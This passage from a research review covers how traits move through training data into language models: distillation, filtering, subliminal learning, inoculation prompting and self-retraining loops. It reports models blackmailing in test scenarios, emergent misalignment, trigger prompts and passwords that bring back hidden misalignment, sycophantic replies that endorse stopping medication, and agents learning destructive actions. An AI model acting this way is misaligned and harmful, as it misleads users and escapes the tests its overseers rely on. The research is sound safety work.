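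The researchers think the character weakened because all of the training data was chat, so the students partly tied their persona to that format. Another possible explanation is that the models dropped their persona because they were writing an email. To test this, the researchers removed the agent instructions and asked each model to draft the email. Most of the weakening came from the agent setting and a smaller part from the email itself. This result also counts against a third explanation, that the classifier could not recognise a persona in an email because it had been trained on chat replies.

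The check supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't settle it. It removed the tools, the long system prompt and the sequence of steps together, so any of them could have suppressed the character. The size of the drop also varied a lot between personas, and the largest model had only 8 billion parameters. A more direct test would train two students on equal amounts of data, one on chats alone and the other on a mix of chats and tool-use tasks, and compare their emails.

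A weaker persona in an email isn't always a fault, since a user may enjoy a sarcastic assistant and still want it to write politely to a landlord. The trait description should specify whether the trait belongs in text the model writes for other people. If it does belong there, the dataset needs rollouts from tool-use tasks, like those Højmark and colleagues used for their gpt-oss-120b model organisms.

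### Equal scores, different models

Two students can get the same score on a behavioural test and still differ internally. The researchers matched the strength of the three quirks so that they could study such differences. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. They gave it the difference between the trained and original models' activations on prompts unrelated to the quirk. They then gave its descriptions to another model, without telling it the quirk, and asked it to identify the quirk.

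It succeeded 41.1% of the time on average for models trained directly on a quirk. For models that had learned the quirk from the replies of one of those models (the teacher), it succeeded only 16.3% of the time, although they showed the quirk about as often. That average was 28.9% when the teacher had trained on chat replies and 5.6% when it had trained with DPO.

*The Model Organism Lottery* suggests that the style of the training data may explain part of the difference. Data written to install a quirk often reads unnaturally, and training on it may leave traces in the activations even when the quirk's subject doesn't come up. In another model's replies, the quirk appears in that model's ordinary style, so a student trained on them may not pick up those traces. Consistent with this, the submarine quirk was harder to detect in models trained on newly generated examples than in models trained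 on adapted ones, though it was about equally strong in both. The paper does not identify which features of the data were responsible.

Training the cake models again with the examples in a different order changed the results little, so chance in the training order probably wasn't the cause. Mixing in ordinary data probably wasn't the cause either, because it had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, it made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

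Two models that show a trait at the same rate can still behave differently. If each shows a quirk in 30% of replies, one might always show it on the same 30% of prompts, while the other shows it occasionally on all of them. On military prompts, the OLMo submarine models mentioned submarines about as often when they were trained on documents as when they were trained in other ways. But another model could often guess the document-trained models' quirk from their replies to unrelated prompts, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison. Anyone comparing two students should therefore match them on leakage into unrelated replies as well as on expression, and sample several replies to each prompt to see where the trait appears.

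## Removing or containing a trait through the training data

A developer can also use trait scores to keep a trait out of a model. Suppose a teacher model has written 10,000 replies for training a new assistant, and some of them defer to users' mistakes. The developer scores every reply with the sycophancy rubric, drops those above a cutoff and trains the student model on the rest. This should work if the student would learn to defer mainly from the replies the filter removes.

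SFT data is a sensible place to look for unwanted traits. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* suggests that most safety-relevant properties of the Gemini models come from pretraining and SFT together, rather than from other stages such as reinforcement learning. The paper does not claim that this holds for other model families.

### Filtering narrow harmful data

Filtering has worked best against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. *Conditional misalignment* recounts the original case from 2025, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced the effect even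 with harmless replies that expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Someone who builds a dataset for one narrow trait may therefore change the model's behaviour much more broadly.

Rosser and Lee tested four methods for finding the training examples responsible for emergent misalignment. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, ranked all of them with each method, removed the top 6,000 and retrained the model. The methods were a judge with a rubric, a probe (a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input), a comparison of how training shifts the activations, and EK-FAC, which uses gradients to estimate each example's influence.

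| Method of choosing what to remove | Harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0.00% |

The judge missed 163 harmful examples, too few to produce a misaligned answer in 800 attempts. EK-FAC removed more harmful examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, so the result depended on which examples were removed as well as how many. The test was easier than most real cases because half of the data was harmful and the researchers removed exactly as many examples as there were harmful ones.

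Selection can also be used to weaken a trait. In *Concept Influence* (2026), removing the most influential examples reduced a model's score for "evil", while training on only the top 10–20% could raise the score above that from training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the score rose at least tenfold, from about 1%.

### Habits that survive filtering

Rosser and Lee then tried the same methods on seven habits of OLMo 3, a model with public training data. They took the 7-billion-parameter version from before SFT and trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its SFT data. The habits included bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each habit and method, they removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the adapter and tested it on 100 questions.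 As a control, they removed the same number of examples at random.

Only refusal fell clearly further than in the control runs. About 0.2% of the examples contained the word "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data also did not change the share of answers with bold text.

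Many of the habits did not depend on training examples that showed them. A model trained only on coding problems still leaned liberal and presented both sides, but it did not become more likely to refuse. Refusals returned when the researchers added back the examples that the judge or the probe had linked to refusal, so a student seems to learn refusal from particular examples.

These results come from a low-compute imitation of OLMo's real training. Only 49% of the adapter's answers counted as usable replies from an assistant, compared with 98% for the published model. In one run, removing examples seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that run had mostly failed to turn the model into an assistant, so the references may have dropped because the student got worse overall.

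### Dropping prompts and replacing replies

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published experiments on three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT. Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, who supervised the OLMo study, also worked on these experiments. The first trait is date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026. The team measured it on 800 requests to summarise documents from that year. The second is blackmail, measured as the share of runs in which the model blackmails someone in an artificial scenario. For the third, negative emotion, a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and a judge rates the emotion in the model's replies from 0 to 10.

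The researchers drew 10,000 random prompts from OLMo's SFT data and collected four sets of responses to them. One set was the original responses in OLMo's data, generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher and largely disappeared with the other teachers. Since the prompts were the same, the responses must have caused most of the difference. By contrast, negative emotion fell when the researchers switched to OLMo's prompts, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

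Next, the researchers looked for the responses responsible. A judge found 734 prompts where the Gemini or OLMo response mentioned a date, and 540 where either response involved roleplay. The researchers changed only the responses to one of these groups of prompts and retrained. Changing the date group gave these results for date confusion, and changing the roleplay group gave the same pattern for blackmail.

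| Responses to the chosen prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | OLMo data | Present |
| OLMo data | Gemini | Absent |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini | Present |
| None (prompts dropped) | OLMo data | Absent |

Replacing about 7% of Gemini's responses removed date confusion, and replacing about 5% removed blackmail. Dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. The replacements show the student how to treat a date, for example. Without them, the data has no such examples, and the student seems to generalize from Gemini's other responses. For sycophancy, this suggests replacing each deferential reply with a correction from another model, rather than deleting both the reply and the user's message.

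The causes of date confusion were spread more widely through the data than those of blackmail. When the researchers replaced random shares of the OLMo data with Gemini responses, date confusion rose roughly in proportion, while blackmail needed fewer Gemini examples. They also tested groups of prompts that drew refusals or talk of being in a simulation. None of these groups affected date confusion more than expected from its size, but almost all affected blackmail. Gemini's responses to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the mix, increased blackmail. The researchers think that Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to roleplay, and that the student picks up this inclination.

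Lack of ability could explain some of the blackmail result, since OLMo itself almost never noticed the opportunity, and Flash trained on OLMo data noticed it slightly less often than the other Flash students. But ability can't be the whole explanation, because the OLMo-trained student still had the lowest blackmail rate when counting only runs where the student noticed the opportunity. The team calls the results preliminary and has not yet tried replacing responses to Gemini's own SFT prompts.

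### Why a trait can survive filtering

One possible explanation is that the judge misses mild examples, and the student generalises from them to the full trait. The Gemini experiments can't rule this out, but it fits the OLMo results less well, because the student still used bold text after every bold marker was deleted from the training data, and training on coding problems alone produced political leanings. The judge in the OLMo study may also have looked for the wrong things, since it was told to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect influences such as deference, but the other three methods did no better.

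Another explanation is that the student infers a persona from the whole dataset. If thousands of replies suggest a certain kind of assistant, the student adopts that assistant's other habits too, including ones the filter removed. Rosser and Lee favour a related explanation, that OLMo had already learned several assistant personas before SFT because an earlier training stage included instructions and reasoning. When they started from a model trained without that stage, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for the remark about valid feelings. In Gemini, the gradual effect of random replacement is mild evidence for a persona. The differences between the three traits count against the simplest version of this explanation, in which a single "Gemini-ness" would produce all three.

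Prompts can also leave the desired behaviour unspecified, so that the student falls back on its pretraining. This can't be the main cause of date confusion or blackmail, because both changed while the prompts stayed the same. It remains a plausible main cause of negative emotion. The changes in date confusion and blackmail also make it less likely that pretraining fixed them in Gemini regardless of the SFT data. But earlier training is the main suspected cause of OLMo's general assistant habits.

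The remaining possibility is that the teacher's text carries hidden signals that no judge of its meaning could detect. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely for Gemini, because the teacher and the student began from different initial weights, and known cases usually depend on shared ones. The students also showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers, so they did not simply copy the teachers' rates.

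### Subliminal learning

Hidden signals do exist in other settings. Cloud and colleagues used the name subliminal learning for the effect where a student acquires a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example in which the teacher is prompted to be obsessed with cats and then continues lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers sometimes favours cats.

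Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that share their starting weights. A small step of training on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. A simplified version shows why. Let $d$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs on the training prompts respond to a change in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jd$. If the student takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J d$, and

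$$d \cdot (\eta J^\top J d) = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The step can't point away from $d$. A student with different starting weights would have a different matrix, and the product could have either sign. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the trait will become visible, since the movement may be tiny. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that has the trait only because of a prompt, because that teacher's weights haven't changed.

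Prompted teachers still pass on traits. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, using supervised fine-tuning and unusually strict filters. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a particular animal and had it write number lists, code, mathematical reasoning, news summaries and lists of names, colours or minerals. Rules removed mentions of the animal, and then GPT-4.1 judged whether the remaining replies contained subtler references. A reply was kept only if the judge gave any answer other than "no reference" a probability below one in 100 million. For lists of people's names from a teacher that loved lions, the judge cut 24,857 lists to 5,590 and removed every list containing "Lionel" or "Leo".

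Students trained on up to 10,000 surviving examples still acquired preferences in every task. Lists of names strongly passed on preferences for all nine animals, but news summaries passed on a preference for whales almost every time and never one for giraffes. The reasoning tasks showed much less transfer until the test questions also asked for reasoning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests in its title that the effect depends on LoRA. These experiments don't settle that, because they all used one model and rank-8 LoRA.

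The model that writes a trait dataset under an elicitation prompt is often also the model that is later fine-tuned on it. A reply that scores zero for sycophancy may therefore still carry some of the trait. It is safer to generate replay data and ordinary replies without the elicitation prompt than to reuse the prompted model's rejected replies.

Other attempts to clean the data have had mixed results. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), transfer remained in many configurations even after the teacher's text was paraphrased. Some students' animal preferences also changed after training on data from a neutral teacher, so a changed preference is not always evidence of transfer. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students learned a preference for destructive actions from filtered records of an agent's work. An extra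 judge removed one of 1,200 records, and transfer averaged 41.8% over three runs, compared with 35.5% before. Removing that one record moved a single run from 8.8% to 27.8%, so chance has a large effect on these results.

*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that filtering individual tokens works much better than removing whole examples. Filtering worked best on tokens where teachers with different biases would write different things. Egan and colleagues instead edited the trained weights. They looked for a direction of change shared by students trained on different tasks, since the skills learned depend on the task while the trait is common to all of them. Removing that direction suppressed the animal preference with little harm to task performance. Their method needs several datasets from the same teacher, but it doesn't require knowing the trait in advance.

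### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed the teacher's text altogether. Their results come from reinforcement learning, not SFT. A student with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge that preferred one animal scored them. The student never saw anything the judge wrote. For each prompt, the student wrote eight lists, and the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), converted their scores $r_i$ into

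$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight. Training makes lists with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. A judge's slight preference for certain letters or larger numbers can therefore affect the student.

Kim and Choi compared students whose judges preferred different animals. Of 48 experiments, two failed a validity check and 17 showed transfer at a false-discovery rate of 5%, so about one in twenty such findings should be false. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several experiments the animals that students named hardly changed. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges, the transfer disappeared. They also report that judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers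 could affect students' answers.

The judge was normally the student's own base model, and the researchers detected no transfer with judges from another model family. They scored each text by the probability the judge assigned to it, rather than asking for a rating against a rubric, and they trained for 80 updates instead of selecting a dataset once. The experiments did not test whether a judge passes traits to the student when it selects replies for SFT, but choosing a judge from a different model family is an easy precaution.

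### Adding better examples

If dropping bad examples is not enough, a developer can add examples of the behaviour they want. In preference training, they can do this simply by swapping the labels on the chosen and rejected replies. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traced a harmful kind of compliance in OLMo 2 to part of its DPO data. Removing the responsible pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, swapping their labels reduced it by 78%, and removing the contributions of the models behind the problem reduced it by 85%. At scale, swapping labels modestly reduced other abilities, while the tests detected no such loss from filtering.

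SFT on the opposite trait can have a strong effect as well. In the study of destructive agents, students whose teacher preferred reversible actions chose them in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the original model. The data filter had removed only destructive actions, so the students may simply have imitated the reversible ones they saw.

Diluting bad examples with good ones can hide a trait from standard tests without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* tested GPT-4o models trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Apparently the ordinary conversations had taught the models to behave well only in some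 contexts, and a format like that of the code examples still triggered misaligned answers.

The same thing happened with data that differed in subject instead of format. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. Training on good data afterwards worked better, but after 10,000 ordinary conversations, a model first trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt, about ten times its rate without that prompt. Any test of a filtered or diluted model should therefore include prompts that resemble the bad data.

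### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer leaves the unwanted behaviour in the training replies and adds a system prompt instructing the model to produce it. The developer then omits this prompt when people use the model. Keeping the prompt during training reverses the trait procedure, in which the researcher deletes the elicitation prompt before training.

According to Tan and colleagues, the prompt works by making the behaviour less surprising. An instruction to defer makes "Sydney" a likely word in a sycophantic reply, so the word no longer adds much to the loss. Training then puts little pressure on the model to become more deferential in general, and the model can still learn whatever else the replies have in common.

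In one test, researchers rewrote answers to mathematics problems in Spanish and capital letters, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. When the training examples had no system prompt, the model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated conversations. When every example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals. Inoculating against capitals instead suppressed the capitals and kept the Spanish. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and inoculating only the Spanish half produced a model that answered in French.

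With this method, a single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", also greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, cheating at tasks, or odd aesthetic tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The prompt has to describe the trait. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar prompt that left out the errors did not.

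The unwanted trait stays in the model, though, and prompts other than the original can bring it out. Tan and colleagues found that "You write insecure code" made an inoculated model broadly misaligned, although that prompt had not appeared in training. In *Conditional misalignment*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that implied it was Hitler whenever a question used a particular format. Without inoculation, the model gave that name in 31% of replies to such questions. After training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", nine of ten models almost never did so when the prompt was removed, but restoring it raised the rate to nearly 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back, as did the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The effect varied greatly between runs, and with a different inoculation prompt,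 only very similar prompts triggered the persona.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when their activations were closer to those of the inoculation prompt. Activation similarity predicted this effect better than text similarity did. A developer could use it to decide which possible triggers to test first.

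Training a model on its own outputs (on-model data) helps somewhat. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4.1 wrote false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. The researchers filtered these answers and trained GPT-4.1 on them with the same prompt. Prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning then caused no misalignment. The original prompt still caused misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's replies. Including reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem without eliminating it. With Qwen3-32B, on-model data gave no substantial improvement.

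### Stratified inoculation

If every example has an inoculation prompt, none shows the desired behaviour without a request for the unwanted one. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) therefore included a small set of clean examples, which have the desired trait and lack the unwanted one. In their main tests, these made up 5% of the data. They repeated the clean examples to fill 25% of the training positions, and paired them with varied prompts, including neutral instructions, unrelated statements and instructions not to show the unwanted trait. All other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

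The researchers tested six combinations of model and traits. In one, they wanted Mistral Small 3.2 to introduce itself without becoming sycophantic. Stratified inoculation leaked less than ordinary inoculation in all six combinations and kept more of the desired trait on average. It also produced less emergent misalignment in the three that involved harmful advice. It still leaked more than training on a full set of clean examples, which developers would use if they had one.

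Repetition alone did not explain the gains. When the researchers repeated the same clean examples but added the inoculation prompt to them, the results were better than those from ordinary inoculation but worse than those from the stratified version. Training only on the small clean set for the same number of steps made many replies too poor to score.

The stratified models still showed the unwanted trait when a prompt asked for it. Replacing up to half of the bad replies under the inoculation prompt with clean ones reduced the trait under that prompt roughly in proportion. The researchers also tried tying the trait to a password in the prompt. The correct password produced much more of the trait than a wrong or missing one, so a developer could limit the trait by deleting the password from users' requests before they reach the model.

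The method still needs a judge to pick out the clean examples, and one kind of error by the judge matters much more than the other. Leakage rose substantially when Dymkiewicz and colleagues put bad replies among the clean ones, but changed little when they treated clean replies as bad and inoculated them. For sycophancy, the developer should therefore count a reply as clean only if its sycophancy score is very low, even if few examples qualify. With enough repetition, a clean set of 1% of the data still reduced leakage.

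## Retraining a model on its own outputs

Fine-tuning a student on its own outputs can change how often it shows a trait only through imperfect copying, chance in the sample, or a filter. Suppose a student shows the trait on 60% of held-out prompts, and a researcher tries to strengthen the trait by fine-tuning the student on new replies it gives without an elicitation prompt. If the student copied its own outputs perfectly, it would still show the trait 60% of the time.

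Roe and colleagues tested this loop without a filter:

1. They fine-tuned the original model on a small seed dataset of replies that show the trait, which produced the seed model.
2. The seed model answered open-ended questions about work, health and other personal dilemmas.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these answers.
4. The new model answered more questions, and they repeated the third step with its answers.

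Only the data pass from one cycle to the next. The judge measured each model, but did not select its training data.

The seven traits were bliss (a mystical, effusive tone), "lucky" (superstitious optimism), hopelessness, sycophancy, misalignment, misanthropy and a bearish view of NVIDIA. If $s(M)$ is a model's mean trait score out of 100, a run counts as amplification when

$$\max_{j \geq 4}\,\big[s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}})\big] \geq 15$$

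where $M_j$ is the model after cycle $j$. One cycle at or after the fourth is enough. The researchers call a falling score decay and a roughly constant one maintenance.

### Repeated supervised fine-tuning

With SFT on chat replies, amplification was rare and depended on tiny changes in the data. When Qwen3-4B started from 24 "lucky" examples, bliss amplified with 30 or 40 new replies per cycle. With 26 examples, it decayed to almost zero by the sixth cycle. With larger samples of 250 or 1,000 replies per cycle, bliss stayed roughly constant, and it lasted at least 20 cycles when there were enough seed examples.

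Chance may explain part of this pattern. Suppose a share $p_0$ of the seed model's replies show the trait, and each new model reproduces exactly the share in its $n$ training replies. The expected share never changes, but after $k$ cycles its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p_k) = p_0(1-p_0)\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^k\right]$$

Biologists use the same formula for genetic drift in small populations. If the trait starts in 50% of replies, the standard deviation of its share after six cycles is 21 percentage points with 30 replies per cycle and 4 points with 1,000. Small samples can therefore make the share rise sharply or collapse by chance. Real students also copy incompletely, which tends to lower the share because each one starts from a model without the trait.

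The researchers also trained models on free-form documents, which the previous model wrote from neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition". Training amplified the trait in only 12 of 270 trials: five for bliss, five for the NVIDIA trait and two for misalignment. In the examples they highlight for Qwen3-32B, the trait was amplified with 30 documents per cycle but held steady or decayed with 50.

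### Repeating the runs that amplified

Roe and colleagues then repeated SFT settings that had amplified the trait, using new random seeds. In one version, they kept the original seed model and changed the random seeds only for the later sampling and training. In the other, they also retrained the seed model.

| Trait and setting | Amplified, same seed model | Amplified, retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
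| Bliss, falling learning rate | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Bliss, constant learning rate | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| NVIDIA bear | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, weights carried over | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Of the 43 repeats that amplified the trait, 36 were for hopelessness. For the other traits, 7 of 110 repeats did, even though the researchers had picked these settings because they amplified the trait the first time.

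The rate was low with retrained seed models because they often had hardly any of the trait, which left later cycles little to amplify. For hopelessness, 14 seed examples were just enough to bring the seed model's score above 5, 16 brought it above 40, and 18 brought it above 80. Because the score rose so steeply, retraining with a new random seed could leave the model with almost none of the trait. The 1 in 170 rate therefore reflects how hard the whole run is to reproduce, and is a poor estimate of the risk for a model that already has a strong trait.

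A preference for owls also decayed slowly when models were retrained on lists of numbers. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output containing words, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and repeated the process for ten generations. The model trained directly to prefer owls mentioned them in every test reply. The first generation trained on numbers mentioned them in 55.6% of replies and the tenth in 21.1%, compared with none of 300 replies from the original model. These figures come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because many of the first model's outputs passed the filter.

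The tenth-generation models never mentioned owls when Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default system prompt, which had been present throughout training. But the models' activations were still shifted in the direction associated with the owl preference. When the researchers added these shifts to the original model, it mentioned owls in 18.9% of replies without the system prompt. Anyone checking whether a trait has faded over several rounds should therefore test both with and without the training system prompt.

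### Repeated preference training

DPO gave a different result when each cycle started from the latest model's weights. Roe and colleagues used the latest model's replies as the chosen ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. Bliss rose strongly, "lucky" rose or held steady in most settings, misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment barely changed. The trait also grew stronger when the rejected replies came from the model two cycles back.

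The DPO loss shows why the changes can build up. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, $\pi_{j-1}$ the latest one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model from which the new cycle starts. With this choice of pairs, the loss is lowest when

$$\log \pi_j(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\big[\log \pi_{j-1}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big] + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Any reply that the latest model favours more than the original did becomes more likely still. If training continues from the latest model, this boost adds to the earlier ones.

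If each cycle restarts from the original model, the student has to relearn the earlier boosts from the new pairs. In the restarted runs, traits mostly persisted or decayed, probably because the main runs made only one pass over 40 to 160 pairs and stopped well short of the optimum. At the values of $\beta$ tested (0.025 to 0.4), the formula predicts that a fully trained student would amplify traits even after a restart. The one restarted setup that did amplify is consistent with this explanation, since it used a constant learning rate and a larger dataset, and its scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

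Carrying the weights over is not enough to make the trait build up. In their online summary, Roe and colleagues report that SFT with carried-over weights did not reproduce the DPO result. With DPO, the build-up also requires a consistent preference for the newer model's replies. A company could create that preference by repeatedly updating a model on ratings from users who like flattery. Restarting each time instead of carrying the weights over would prevent the build-up, but the researchers concede that this is probably unrealistic because companies want improvements to accumulate.

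### Stronger traits and worse text

When a trait did amplify, the text usually got worse. The "lucky" model's replies, for example, became mostly emojis. A "hopeless" Llama model repeated "I'm sorry, I'm sorry", and a "hopeless" Qwen model often echoed the prompt word for word. Block perplexity can detect loops like these that ordinary perplexity misses, but only if the blocks are short, because a long block contains enough of the loop to become predictable too.

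Under DPO, shorter sentences were often the main sign of decline, but the researchers also tracked the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a reply. The branching factor rose at first along with the "lucky" trait, so the model was not settling on one stock reply. In the three runs where coherence fell sharply, it rose and then dropped. A falling branching factor is therefore a useful warning to check alongside the trait score.

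Repeated training can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own outputs, sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text rose with each successive model, from the first to the fifth.

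Roe and colleagues see the loss of coherence as a partial safeguard, because a model with an extreme trait becomes less useful. Sycophancy is a worrying exception because the amplified SFT models stayed superficially fluent. Their replies followed a template of praise ("You're not just X, you're Y") and endorsed stopping medication or maxing out credit cards. A coherence filter would probably pass many of these replies.

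### What selection in each round would change

The trait procedure filters its data, and Roe and colleagues acknowledge that real training pipelines select data more carefully than theirs did. The effect of filtering in every round depends on the filtering rule.

Repeating the filtering and retraining with the same cutoff can make a trait more consistent, but pushing the trait further requires a higher cutoff each round, as Gulcehre and colleagues used. If the first student copied its filtered data perfectly, all its replies would pass the same filter again, and the second round would change nothing. In practice, students write some replies that fail, and a second round can remove those from the training data.

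Each round of training on the best of $K$ replies shifts the model further toward high scores. Let $F$ be the share of the original model's replies that score below some level. The share for the best of $K$ replies is $F^K$, and if the student copies those perfectly, a second round gives $(F^K)^K = F^{K^2}$. Two rounds of best-of-four are then as selective as one round of best-of-16, and three rounds match best-of-64. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that best-of-$N$ selection makes an unwanted behaviour more common when the highest-reward replies contain a disproportionate amount of it. A larger $N$ gives those replies more weight. Repeated rounds can therefore make selection strong enough for a judge's flaws to dominate, even if each round seems mild.

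Most judges also make errors, which gives even a fixed filter something to do in later rounds. Suppose the judge passes a share $a$ of the replies with some feature and a share $b$ of the rest. With perfect copying, the odds of the feature after $k$ rounds are

$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^k$$

In the earlier example of replies that open with a compliment, 30% of rollouts had the opening, and the judge passed them twice as often as the rest. The share rises to 46% after one round, 63% after two and 77% after three. The same calculation applies to the trait. If imperfect copying halves the odds of the trait in each round, but the filter passes trait replies three times as often as others, the odds still rise by half. Selection could therefore make the trait more common in a loop where it would otherwise decay, and would also make other features the judge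 prefers more common.

There is some evidence from reinforcement learning that a judge's side preferences build up during training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) trained one model with judges told to emphasise or suppress each of 20 values. After 1,000 steps, training with judges that emphasised supportiveness had produced 6.0 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training with judges that suppressed it. The gap for social harmony was 4.0 points. A researcher selecting for warmth over several rounds should therefore measure sycophancy too.

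### Experiments that select in every round

The closest experiments select for something simpler than a personality trait. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) studied a loop in which a model's owner and then its users choose which outputs to keep. They prove that if both prefer the same outputs, all others disappear exponentially fast. If their preferences only partly overlap, only the outputs that both rate most highly remain. A trait judge and a coherence judge could fill these two roles, and the model would narrow towards replies that both rate highly.

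Falahati and colleagues tested the theory with GPT-2, a small language model, by selecting for sentences of exactly four words. The average length reached four words within ten iterations. Length is easy to score correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the judge can mistake gushing for deference.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied retraining with imperfect filters. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own outputs for 40 rounds. The digits became clearer when the outputs were filtered and degraded badly when they were not. In a simpler statistical model, they prove that the loop eventually converges to whatever the filter treats as correct. A stricter filter changes the speed of convergence but not the end point. For a trait dataset, this suggests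 that early rounds may improve the student while later ones mainly teach it the judge's version of the trait.

More accurate checks can help if they are frequent enough. In reinforcement learning with a flawed automatic checker, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that using an accurate checker at one step in ten mostly fixed runs that had stalled, but runs that were collapsing needed it at every second step. Researchers selecting for a trait could have people choose the replies in some rounds, though the frequency needed for SFT may be quite different.

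*ColorAgent* (2025) describes a loop closer in form to the trait procedure. Its agent attempts tasks on a device, several filters check each attempt for qualities such as task completion and coherent reasoning, and the agent trains on the attempts that pass before the next cycle. However, these filters select for skill, and task success is easier to verify than personality.

The choice of prompts can also concentrate the trait without a filter. In the introspection stage of Open Character Training, the student trained on its own text about its character, and its persona became more persistent. That stage kept the previous stage's weights and used prompts about the character, whereas Roe and colleagues asked about everyday dilemmas. Maiya and colleagues also found that the student's conversations with itself were much more varied than its answers about itself, and that including the conversations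 reduced the decline in quality after training.

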